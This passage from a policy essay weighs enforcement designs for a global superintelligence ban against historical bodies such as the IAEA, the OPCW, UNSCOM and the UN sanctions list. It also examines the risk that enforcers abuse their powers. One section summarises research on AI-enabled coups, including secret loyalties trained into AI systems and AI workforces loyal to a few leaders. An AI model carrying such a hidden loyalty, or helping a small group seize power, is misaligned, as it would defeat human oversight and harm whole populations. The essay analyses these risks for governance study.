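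The IAEA's board can't authorise force, but its decisions can affect how others justify using it. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The IAEA also has much weaker rights in the United States and China, which choose the civilian facilities they offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules would have little access to the two countries most likely to build ASI.

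The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in any other member's territory. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is in order and notifies the host at least twelve hours before the inspectors arrive. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. Every member receives the final report. If the accuser abused the procedure, the council considers whether to make it pay some of the cost.

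A single refusal stops a search under the MIRI draft, whereas a chemical weapons search goes ahead unless 31 governments object. But in the Convention's first 28 years, no member used this procedure or the separate one for investigating alleged chemical attacks, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments chose improvised missions instead, in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Inspectors might also struggle to start quickly, because in May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named airports or other entry points for them, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies.

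The staff can't make up for the members' reluctance. In October 2025 the Director-General told the council that the Convention does not let the Secretariat start an investigation itself, according to OPCW (2025). Sudan's army, for example, allegedly dropped chlorine from aircraft in September 2024, which the government denies. More than two years later, some members had asked for an explanation under Article IX, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan had a seat on the council examining the allegations. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that it will lose the seat when a new term begins in May 2027. Sudan could not block a decision alone on a council of 41, but it could have blocked every decision on a council of two that decided by consensus.

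Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also used majority voting to get around a veto. In June 2018, after Russia had ended the joint investigation in Syria, they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Three years later they suspended Syria's voting rights. They restored those rights in July 2026, after the Assad government fell, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, the other members could not suspend the voting rights of the United States or China.

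### A prosecutor and a judge

Governments have a say in the decision to search in all of these bodies. The ICC is more independent, because its prosecutor can open an investigation without any government's request if the judges find a reasonable basis for it. The Security Council can suspend an investigation for a year at a time, but only by passing a resolution, so a permanent member can use its veto to protect an investigation as well as to obstruct one.

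A prosecutor for AI crimes could take the customs records and the employee's statement to a judge and ask for a search warrant. The judge would apply the same test to a building in Nevada as to one in a small country, and a higher court could correct mistakes. Governments would have less opportunity to use searches against rivals, but they would still supply most of the intelligence and could choose which cases to reveal.

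The ICC's procedure would be too slow to stop a training run. In November 2017 its prosecutor asked to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by American forces. The judges refused in April 2019, partly because they expected little cooperation from the governments concerned, and appeal judges overturned the refusal in March 2020. A thousand H100s could complete about seventy training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the time between the request and the appeal ruling. An AI court would need a judge on call at all hours, as many national courts have, and police willing to carry out its warrants.

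### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered a much stronger system once before. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to bring atomic energy under control. The American government asked a group of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member.

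The advisers concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous operation, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. Countries would keep only safer work, such as producing isotopes for medicine. Violations would be much easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and plants on their own territory.

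The equivalent for AI would be an international body that owned every large cluster of chips. Miotti's treaty goes some way towards this. Its future agency would research powerful AI as well as enforce the ban, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the atomic plan, and Baruch added provisions for punishment. In a speech on 14 June 1946, he said that violators must face swift and certain penalties, and that no country should be able to use its veto to escape them. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working.

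The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own draft convention. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. The convention would declare violations a most serious crime against humanity, and each country would pass laws to punish offenders severely. But it provided for no international inspectors. Some of today's calls to criminalize superintelligence resemble Gromyko's draft because they would create a very grave crime but hardly any means of discovering who had committed it.

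Soviet officials objected that, under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs during a transition of uncertain length while other countries opened their mines and factories to outsiders. They also objected that an authority with a majority of American allies would control an important part of the Soviet economy, and that the Soviet Union had joined the UN on the understanding that it would have a veto. Stalin was already building a bomb. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen Lilienthal's group, also disliked Baruch's additions. He thought punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rules.

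The UN commission endorsed the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have rejected any plan that stopped him from getting the bomb, so the failure can't be blamed entirely on the attempt to abolish the veto. But the plan needed the Soviet Union, and Baruch's rule gave it one more reason to refuse. The MIRI team avoids that problem by giving both indispensable countries a veto.

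The table compares the seven designs.

| Design | Who orders a search | Who sees the results | Who orders force | Who can block a search | Who reviews decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China together | The United States and China | Any member | The United States or China | The United States and China together |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | A majority of a council of fifteen | The council | Any member | No single council member | The council, which reports on uses of force to all members |
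| Security Council | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | The Security Council | The Security Council | Any permanent member | No higher body |
| IAEA | The Director General or the board | The agency and its board | Nobody; the board can refer a case to the Security Council | The suspected state, by refusing entry | The board |
| Chemical weapons regime | Any member | All members | Nobody; members can refer a case to the UN | Three-quarters of the council | The council and then all members |
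| Prosecutor and judges | A judge, at the prosecutor's request | The prosecutor, the court and eventually the defence | Nobody | A judge | Appeal judges |
| Baruch Plan | The international authority | The authority | The UN, without a veto for violators | No single country | Never settled |

### The same thousand chips in two countries

Suppose first that the building is in a small country outside the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, its government has no duty to admit inspectors. Sanctions would be too slow, so any member, including a neighbour with an old grudge, could decide the case was urgent and attack. The neighbour's evidence might be only the customs records and the testimony of one unhappy former employee. If either the United States or China approved the attack, the council could not condemn it. Fifteen members might judge the neighbour more fairly, but they too would do so only after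 the attack.

The Security Council could order the country to let inspectors in, and probably would if no permanent member wanted to protect it. Backed by a threat of force, such an order is the most likely of these designs to get a weak state searched before anyone bombs it. An agency like the IAEA or the OPCW would have no right of entry in a country that hadn't joined, and would have to report its suspicions to the UN. A judge could issue a warrant, but the prosecutor would have nobody to carry it out. Baruch's authority would have faced a similar problem with a country that stayed outside, though no great power could have used a veto to protect a violator.

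If the building is in Nevada, China would ask for a search under the MIRI draft, and the United States could refuse. China's one strong means of pressure would then be to hold up all of America's legal training runs above 10²² FLOP until inspectors were let into the site. It could do this because Chinese and American inspectors must both approve every run above that size in any member country. The United States could do the same if the building were in Guizhou. The two governments would probably bargain in private. They might agree to a search or agree to ignore each other's violations, and no other member could force a search.

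A council of fifteen could vote for the search over American objections. The United States could then refuse entry or reject the proposed inspectors, since the draft requires the inspected country to approve the team. If the Security Council had to authorise the search, the United States would veto it. An agency with the IAEA's powers would have to ask the United States for permission.

Under the chemical weapons rule, a country as small as Fiji could demand the search, and American diplomats would have twelve hours to find the 31 votes needed to block it. But when Congress passed the law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Even a host that cooperates can keep inspectors out of the suspected site for up to 108 hours after they land. The twelve hours' notice brings the total delay to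 five days, which is enough time to complete two-fifths of the training run or erase most of the evidence.

A judge's warrant would probably go unexecuted in either country. But it would be a public finding, by people who didn't work for a rival government, that the evidence justified a search. American voters, the project's own engineers and allied governments might take that more seriously than a Chinese accusation. None of these designs would make it possible to force a search on a nuclear-armed country. They differ in whether the rest of the world would learn that the country had refused, which could matter a great deal to other governments deciding whether to keep observing the ban.

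### Members without a vote

Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would at first have a vote on searches and the rules. Other countries would have to open their large clusters to monitoring and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs. They could complain, request inspections or suggest amendments, and the council might invite them to a discussion. They could also attend a conference every three years to review the agreement.

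A member country's obligations could also grow without its consent. An amendment takes effect for all members as soon as the United States and China agree on it, even if other parliaments have not ratified it. A country that objects can leave only by giving up its large clusters. The agreement also denies AI chips to non-members, including those that never joined. *A Tentative Draft* instead lets any member, however small, block a change to its main text by voting against it, even if the change is necessary. A majority of the council can still adjust the technical limits.

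Countries have accepted unequal terms before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Many of them think the five have broken that promise, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement, members without a vote would get access to chips and, if the advocates are right about the danger, protection from extinction. A government that believed in the danger might consider this a good deal, but one that doubted it would see two rivals dividing control of the most important technology in the world.

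The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, so both countries could ask for a council seat in return for their cooperation. Taiwan has TSMC but would find it much harder to get a seat, since China claims the island and would have to agree.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the AI agreement as it follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Under the AI agreement, the technical body would monitor TSMC's factories and pass everything it learned to Beijing. The government most likely to invade Taiwan would then have detailed information about Taiwan's most valuable industry, and Taiwan would have no vote on how Beijing used its powers under the agreement.

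## Whether the enforcers could dominate everyone else

Most countries would face a less extreme version of Taiwan's danger under a global ban. To stop every forbidden project, the enforcers would have to know where the world's AI chips are, what they are computing and what the leading researchers are working on. They would also need enough force to overcome anyone who refused to stop. All of these powers have other uses. A register of chips is also a list of the organisations that can run AI on a large scale, and inspectors able to shut down a secret laboratory could also switch off a bank or a broadcaster.

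If the enforcers used these powers to weaken competitors, silence critics or keep themselves in office, their victims would normally turn to a rival country strong enough to resist. But the ban works only if no country can defy the enforcers, so a more effective ban would leave victims with less outside help.

This objection is strongest against a single world authority. The MIRI draft has two chief enforcers, the United States and China, and each would have reason to resist the other's abuses. But their rivalry would do little to protect a third country if the two agreed. The draft also does not restrict ordinary computers, at least at first. If better algorithms let people develop dangerous AI on home computers, the enforcers would have to choose between giving up the ban and monitoring almost everyone.

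Nick Bostrom, who imagined a world in which everyone wears a surveillance device, warned that a government might build such a system with good intentions and hardly use it, and a later government could then use it for tyranny. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism". If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the rulers could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Bostrom still thought the risk might be worth taking if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He also suggested that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. But his argument for strong enforcement requires only that somebody can impose the rules, so a single dominant superpower would be enough, even if nobody had consented to its rule.

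### A world with no outside

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explained why it matters so much to have somewhere outside the system. He examined how totalitarian rule ended in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. The Nazis lost a war. The Soviet and Maoist regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their economies had failed. Both regimes had been very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions.

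Caplan thinks the new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out foreign influence, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may eventually become easy to overthrow. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without that risk. A few large totalitarian states would be almost as stable, because none would make the others look bad.

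He expected surveillance to help a regime root out dissent but not to last longer, because the main threat to a regime comes from officials who have privately stopped believing in it. He was more afraid of brain scans that could identify those officials, and of medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. An AI ban would leave the number of countries unchanged, so 0.1% seems the better starting point. But the enforcement agency might grow. Caplan described how a global environmental agency with real power would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and an agency that controlled computing could do the same. If a ban made a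 single world government ten percentage points more likely, his figures would imply about 2.5 percentage points of extra risk.

He also conceded that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is truly doomed without decisive action, though he thought people usually exaggerate such dangers. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that a crusade against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

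In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad. A global AI ban is meant to keep developers from escaping it that way, but it would become oppressive if the same controls followed people who were fleeing something else. A programmer who escaped persecution at home might still need her old government's approval to work in her field.

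Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes the argument in religious terms. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he asked how the Antichrist, the tyrant whom many Christians expect near the end of history, could persuade people to accept a one-world state. He answered that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety". Thiel argued that fear of AI would suit this purpose well, because stopping everyone from programming a dangerous system would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". In remarks quoted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he cited the RAND Corporation's interest in "global compute governance" as a real example of the trend.

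Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the theology. Frightened people do accept wider government powers. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. Thiel is less convincing when he says that people should fear a world state more than AI because hardly anyone fears it now, since neglecting a danger doesn't make it larger. He also overstates what a ban would require at the start. The MIRI draft proposes monitoring large clusters, not keystrokes, though he may be right about what a ban would eventually require if algorithms kept improving.

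Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He adds that nobody can discuss a rule's merits with someone who regards its supporters as the Antichrist's helpers. Both criticisms are fair, although Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong. Lichtenberg also reads an attack on technology regulators into *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things. The essay is about Pope Benedict XVI and a rival theologian, and it mentions AI once, in a list of things young people fear.

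In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue on more practical grounds that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient enough to withstand misuse of AI that is widely available. They are criticising policies that keep AI in a few hands, whereas a ban would in principle apply to everyone, but their warning about single points of failure applies to a ban too. Hackers and ambitious politicians would have a strong motive to target an agency that held a map of every large cluster in the world.

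### The enforcers' own project

The enforcers could also secretly build the AI they forbid others to build. A ban makes cheating more valuable, because everyone else has stopped. Without a ban, a developer that pulls ahead can expect rivals to catch up within months, but a government that cheated on a ban for three years might be three years ahead.

The enforcers would also be in the best position to cheat. They would know how inspectors look for hidden clusters, which sites had attracted suspicion and which ideas researchers elsewhere had reported. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each refuse a search of its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar advantage under the Biological Weapons Convention. It was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, while it ran the largest known violation.

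Even a ban enforced in good faith might eventually need an exception. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the October 2025 statement against superintelligence because he thought nobody could prove such a system safe without building one. A ban would therefore need an officially approved project, probably run by governments, which already have armies and police. Scher and colleagues partly support this in MIRI's draft, where they suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a "globally-monitored AI development project". The project's managers would have no competitors, because inspectors would control every other large cluster.

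Supporters of a ban reply that governments would have no reason to cheat. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every state of its sovereignty.

This is persuasive only to a leader who believes control is impossible. Suppose a president thinks losing control of ASI would be ten times as bad as controlling it would be good. Cheating would look worthwhile only if the president were more than 91% sure of keeping control. But if the president also expected a rival to build ASI anyway, much of the danger would exist regardless, and less confidence would be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may weigh the risk of another country's covert project against the risk of abandoning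 the agreement and building ASI themselves.

The temptation would probably grow during a long halt. Researchers would be trying to make ASI controllable, and each success would make a secret project look safer to the government running it.

### Where enforcement powers drifted

Past enforcement bodies suggest how often powers created for one purpose are used for another. The closest comparison is UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, whose work American spies used as cover. It borrowed most of its specialists from governments and depended on those governments for intelligence.

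In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how the country was hiding weapons. The people hiding them belonged to the same security services that protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

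The military analyst William Arkin studied the list of about a hundred targets that the United States and Britain bombed in Iraq in December 1998. He concluded that about half were connected with the regime's leadership and security, and only 13 with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. He thought UNSCOM's work had helped the Americans choose targets.

The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN rather than their own governments. It had much the same rights of access, but its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments give it intelligence without getting any in return. In early 2003 UNMOVIC reported that it had not found the weapons that the US government was sure Iraq had. The comparison with UNSCOM suggests that abuse depends heavily on whom the inspectors work for. If so, the MIRI draft is worrying, because its inspectors would answer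 to the US and Chinese governments.

Interpol shows how governments can misuse even a body with no power to arrest anyone. It passes information between the police forces of 196 countries. A member can use a red notice to ask the others to find a suspect and hold that person for extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids any political activity, but some governments have used notices to pursue exiles.

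Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had criticised a member of Bahrain's ruling family, had fled to Australia and become a refugee there. In November 2018 Thai police arrested him at Bangkok airport because Bahrain had obtained an Interpol red notice against him. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, since its rules forbid notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

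An AI ban would give governments a convenient new accusation, even though most red notices concern ordinary crimes and Interpol now checks them more carefully than it once did. If an engineer criticised her government and then moved abroad, it could charge her with doing restricted research. Foreign police would struggle to judge the charge, because legal and illegal AI research look similar and the government could keep the evidence secret for safety reasons.

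In the latest case, the American AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model was so good at cyberattacks. It later released a weaker public version, Fable 5. According to Miotti, the Trump administration then invoked export controls to keep foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. Miotti cites the episode as evidence that Washington is starting to take AI seriously.

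In this case, one government was able to take an AI product away from customers all over the world, who had no say in the decision. It was not a clear abuse, since American export controls have long covered the release of sensitive technology to foreigners, and it is reasonable to control a powerful hacking tool. The customers could at least turn to other developers, but under a ban, the same enforcers would supervise the data centres of every alternative supplier.

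### Where they did not

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave American and Soviet inspectors intrusive powers, and neither side used them to gain wider control over the other. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated 2,692 of them by the middle of 1991. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, on the date set by the treaty.

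Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other on equal terms, so either side would have risked retaliation if it abused its inspections. The treaty also listed the places that inspectors could visit and limited the number of visits. These limits also made the treaty harder to enforce. When the United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, no inspectors were left to settle the question, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

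Four cases can't show how often enforcement powers stray from their purpose, particularly because critics of enforcement remember the scandals. But the cases differed clearly in who bore the risk. The United States didn't have to admit UNSCOM to its own bases, and Bahrain had little reason to fear a red notice in return for the one against al-Araibi. Under the missile treaty, both sides were subject to the powers they used. An AI ban would give the United States and China the same reason for restraint towards each other, but not towards the other members, which would open their data centres without gaining any right to inspect American or Chinese ones. A ban lasting decades would also need limits that tightened as algorithms improved, so its enforcers' powers would have to grow, whereas the missile inspectors' powers were due to expire.

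### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the draft's central control of AI hardware, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, but they argue that unregulated development is more dangerous. On the present course, they expect a private company to build ASI with very little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If the company could control the system, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might hold unrivalled economic, military or technological power, with few mechanisms to stop them from keeping it for ever. A halt would give everyone else time to build institutions first.

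They also point out that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This is less reassuring than they suggest, because a government that already has such powers can extend them more easily.

Caplan would dispute the main claim. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the world. Caplan answered that modern communications would almost certainly prevent the leader from keeping a monopoly long enough to do so. Competition today gives this some support, since leading developers often match one another within months. But ASI might improve itself faster than rivals could copy it, or its owners might use a short lead to sabotage everyone else.

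*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a very small group could take over a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could make many of those people unnecessary.

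The three researchers who wrote the study for the research group Forethought see several ways this could happen. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or government relies on. A few senior people could also keep the most powerful AI for themselves. The researchers think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Nobody is known to have attempted one, so the study relies on reasoning about how coups work and what AI may soon be able to do.

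Their third scenario weakens a common reassurance. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about whether to ban superintelligence, Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. He may be right, but a company or government planning a coup would use the model in private rather than release it.

The research on coups supports MIRI's view that uncontrolled development could concentrate power, but it also gives a reason to fear the enforcers. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to plot a coup. A ban would restrain AI company leaders but give heads of state and military officials new powers.

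Plotters might not need ASI to stage a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as other developers match Mythos, ever smaller groups will be able to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. A ban on further training that began in 2026 would prevent stronger models, but Mythos would still exist, and governments that ran the monitored data centres could reserve such models for themselves.

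### When a halt would be the smaller risk

Whether a halt makes domination less likely depends on a few unknown quantities. Let *a* be the chance that someone builds ASI if there is no ban, *c* the chance that its builders can control it, and *d* the chance that they then use it to seize lasting power. Without a ban, the risk of domination is *a* × *c* × *d*, and the risk of losing control is *a* × (1 − *c*). Under a ban, let *r* be the chance each year that the enforcers seize lasting power. The risk that they do so within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ.

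The table assumes that *d* is 20%, *r* is 0.1%, and the ban stops all ASI projects while it lasts. It leaves out what happens afterwards.

| Assumptions | Domination by ASI's owners, without a ban | Loss of control, without a ban | Domination by the enforcers, with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of ASI, 50% chance of control, 20-year halt | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| The same, but a 60-year halt | 5% | 25% | 6% |
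| 10% chance of ASI, 50% chance of control, 20-year halt | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% chance of ASI, 5% chance of control, 20-year halt | 0.5% | 47.5% | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how easily the comparison can reverse. The halt reduces the risk of domination only in the top row. In the other rows, the enforcers are the greater danger because the halt lasts too long, ASI was unlikely anyway, or nobody could have controlled it. The bottom row is closest to MIRI's view that developers are not on track to control ASI. MIRI's case for a halt rests mainly on the risk of losing control, but its reply about one to ten people is most persuasive to readers who think control is fairly likely.

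If loss of control is as bad as domination, the halt is safer in every row. That would change if the enforcers were much more likely to abuse their powers. At a risk of 1% a year, a forty-year halt would carry a 33% risk of domination, compared with a combined risk of 30% without a ban in the top row. Caplan's estimate for a world with only one government, 25% over a thousand years, works out at about 0.03% a year. The result also depends on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad, which someone could reject. Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

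Safety research during the halt could also make domination more likely once the halt ended. Suppose the research raised the chance of controlling ASI from 50% to 95%. Extinction would become much less likely, but a would-be dictator would also be more likely to control the system. If the chance that a controllable ASI would be abused in this way stayed at 20%, the chance that a completed ASI led to domination would rise from 10% to 19%. To keep it at 10%, new institutions would have to cut the chance of abuse roughly in half. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might make progress on the concentration of power a condition for lifting the ban, but the leaders judging that progress would include the people whose power was in question.

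## How the enforcers could be held to account

Most abuses of an AI ban would be less serious than a coup. An agency might put an innocent engineer on a list of suspects, or inspectors might switch off a legal data centre because a competitor lied about it. The UN's list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters is probably the best guide to what would happen next. Through it, a small committee of governments punished people worldwide on secret evidence.

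### Yassin Kadi's eleven years on a list

The Security Council created the list in 1999, at first for the Taliban, and required every country to freeze the assets of anyone on it. A committee of the Council's fifteen members ran the list by consensus, so any one member could block a name's removal. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States suspected of links to Osama bin Laden. The United States had requested the listing, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*, and the committee gave Kadi no hearing. The European Union copied the listing into its own law, and European banks froze his money.

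Kadi couldn't sue the UN, so he sued the EU. A lower court rejected his case in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had ordered. In 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed and annulled the EU's measure against him. Statewatch (2012) quotes the court's finding that his rights of defence "were patently not respected", since nobody had told him what the evidence was.

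The judges left the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct the procedure. Officials sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, read his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again, won in 2010, and won the final appeal in July 2013. Most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence for them, according to *Commission v. Kadi*, a journal's summary of the ruling. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012 on its Ombudsperson's recommendation, as the Charity & Security Network recounts. An American court upheld a separate US freeze that same year, and the US government didn't lift it until 2014.

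The UN created the post of Ombudsperson in 2009, under pressure from rulings like the one in Kadi's case. The Ombudsperson questions governments, talks to the listed person and reports to the committee. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members vote to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Disagreement among the members, which used to keep people on the list, now usually leads to their removal.

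The Ombudsperson can't force a government to share its intelligence, and people on most other UN sanctions lists can't use the office. In 2013 the European judges still thought the UN procedure didn't guarantee effective judicial protection (Opinio Juris, *The ECJ’s New Appeal Judgment on Kadi*, 2013). One Ombudsperson, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021, complaining that the office lacked independence.

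Kadi won because European banks obey European courts. The judges had no authority over the UN's list, but they could stop it from having any effect in Europe. National judges could protect people from an AI ban in the same way wherever the enforcers needed local officials to seize chips, cancel visas or make arrests. They could not protect people from an airstrike this way, because it doesn't require the help of local officials.

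### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and sewage from their camp got into the country's largest river system. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people. A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from lawsuits in national courts but also requires it to provide some other way to settle private claims. The UN had promised Haiti a claims commission but never set one up.

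About 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. Fifteen months later it replied that their claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. An American court dismissed a lawsuit in 2015 because of the UN's immunity, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2016. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's response and announced a $400 million plan to help, but governments gave only a small part of the money.

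Without immunity, a government that disliked an inspection could use its own courts to arrest the inspectors or seize their equipment. But with immunity, victims can do little if nobody has set up another remedy before the harm occurs, as happened in Haiti. The Chemical Weapons Convention also exempts its inspectorate from liability if staff leak secrets. If an AI agency copied that rule and an inspector stole a company's model weights, the company could sue only the inspector, and only if the agency's director waived the inspector's immunity.

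### What the wrongly accused could do

Suppose the engineer has broken no rule, but a former colleague reports her for restricted research. Under the MIRI draft, her own country's agency would decide the penalty, so in many countries she could appeal to an independent court. Kadi's case suggests she would need to know the reasons, and she or someone independent would need to see the evidence. She would also need a quick decision, because a wait of eleven years, like Kadi's, would outlast many research careers. A listing that lapsed after sixty days unless the accuser produced evidence would help her more than a right to sue. If her country had no independent courts, an international ombudsperson might be her only recourse.

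A company shut down by mistake would mainly want compensation. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100 chip, a cluster of 10,000 cost roughly $310 million. If the chips are useful for five years, a mistaken shutdown wastes about $5 million worth of hardware a month, apart from lost sales. The company might not recover that money even if it won in court. In a case over the same UN list, the European Court of Justice noted that a lower court had dismissed a compensation claim by another listed man, Hassan. A fund that members paid into before the ban began would be more dependable, and it would give them a financial reason to discourage careless accusations.

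A country would have the most to lose from enforcement and the fewest places to complain about it. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which US officials said was linked to nerve gas production and bin Laden. Their evidence, mainly a soil sample, is still disputed. Sudan asked the Security Council to investigate, but the United States opposed an inquiry and the Council never held one. The factory's owner received no compensation. He sued in American courts, but they refused to judge the president's decision to attack.

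If a state bombed another country's data centre by mistake, that country could sue in the International Court of Justice only if the attacker had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States and China don't accept it in general, though an AI treaty could require them to accept it for disputes about strikes. The MIRI draft doesn't require this, and it creates no court, ombudsperson or compensation fund. Scher and colleagues do say that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of misuse.

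### Stopping a bad decision in time

Requiring enforcers to get a court warrant could prevent searches based only on a rumour or a rival's accusation. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve the warrants. A government would find it awkward to defy a judge it had accepted, but it might consent only to a judge who would reject every warrant.

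Judges can also approve requests too readily. From 1979 to 2012, the secret court that authorises American intelligence surveillance refused 11 of almost 34,000 requests. This figure overstates the court's leniency, because officials withdrew or rewrote many weak requests. Still, the judges normally heard only the government's side. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the requests to the court to monitor a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign.

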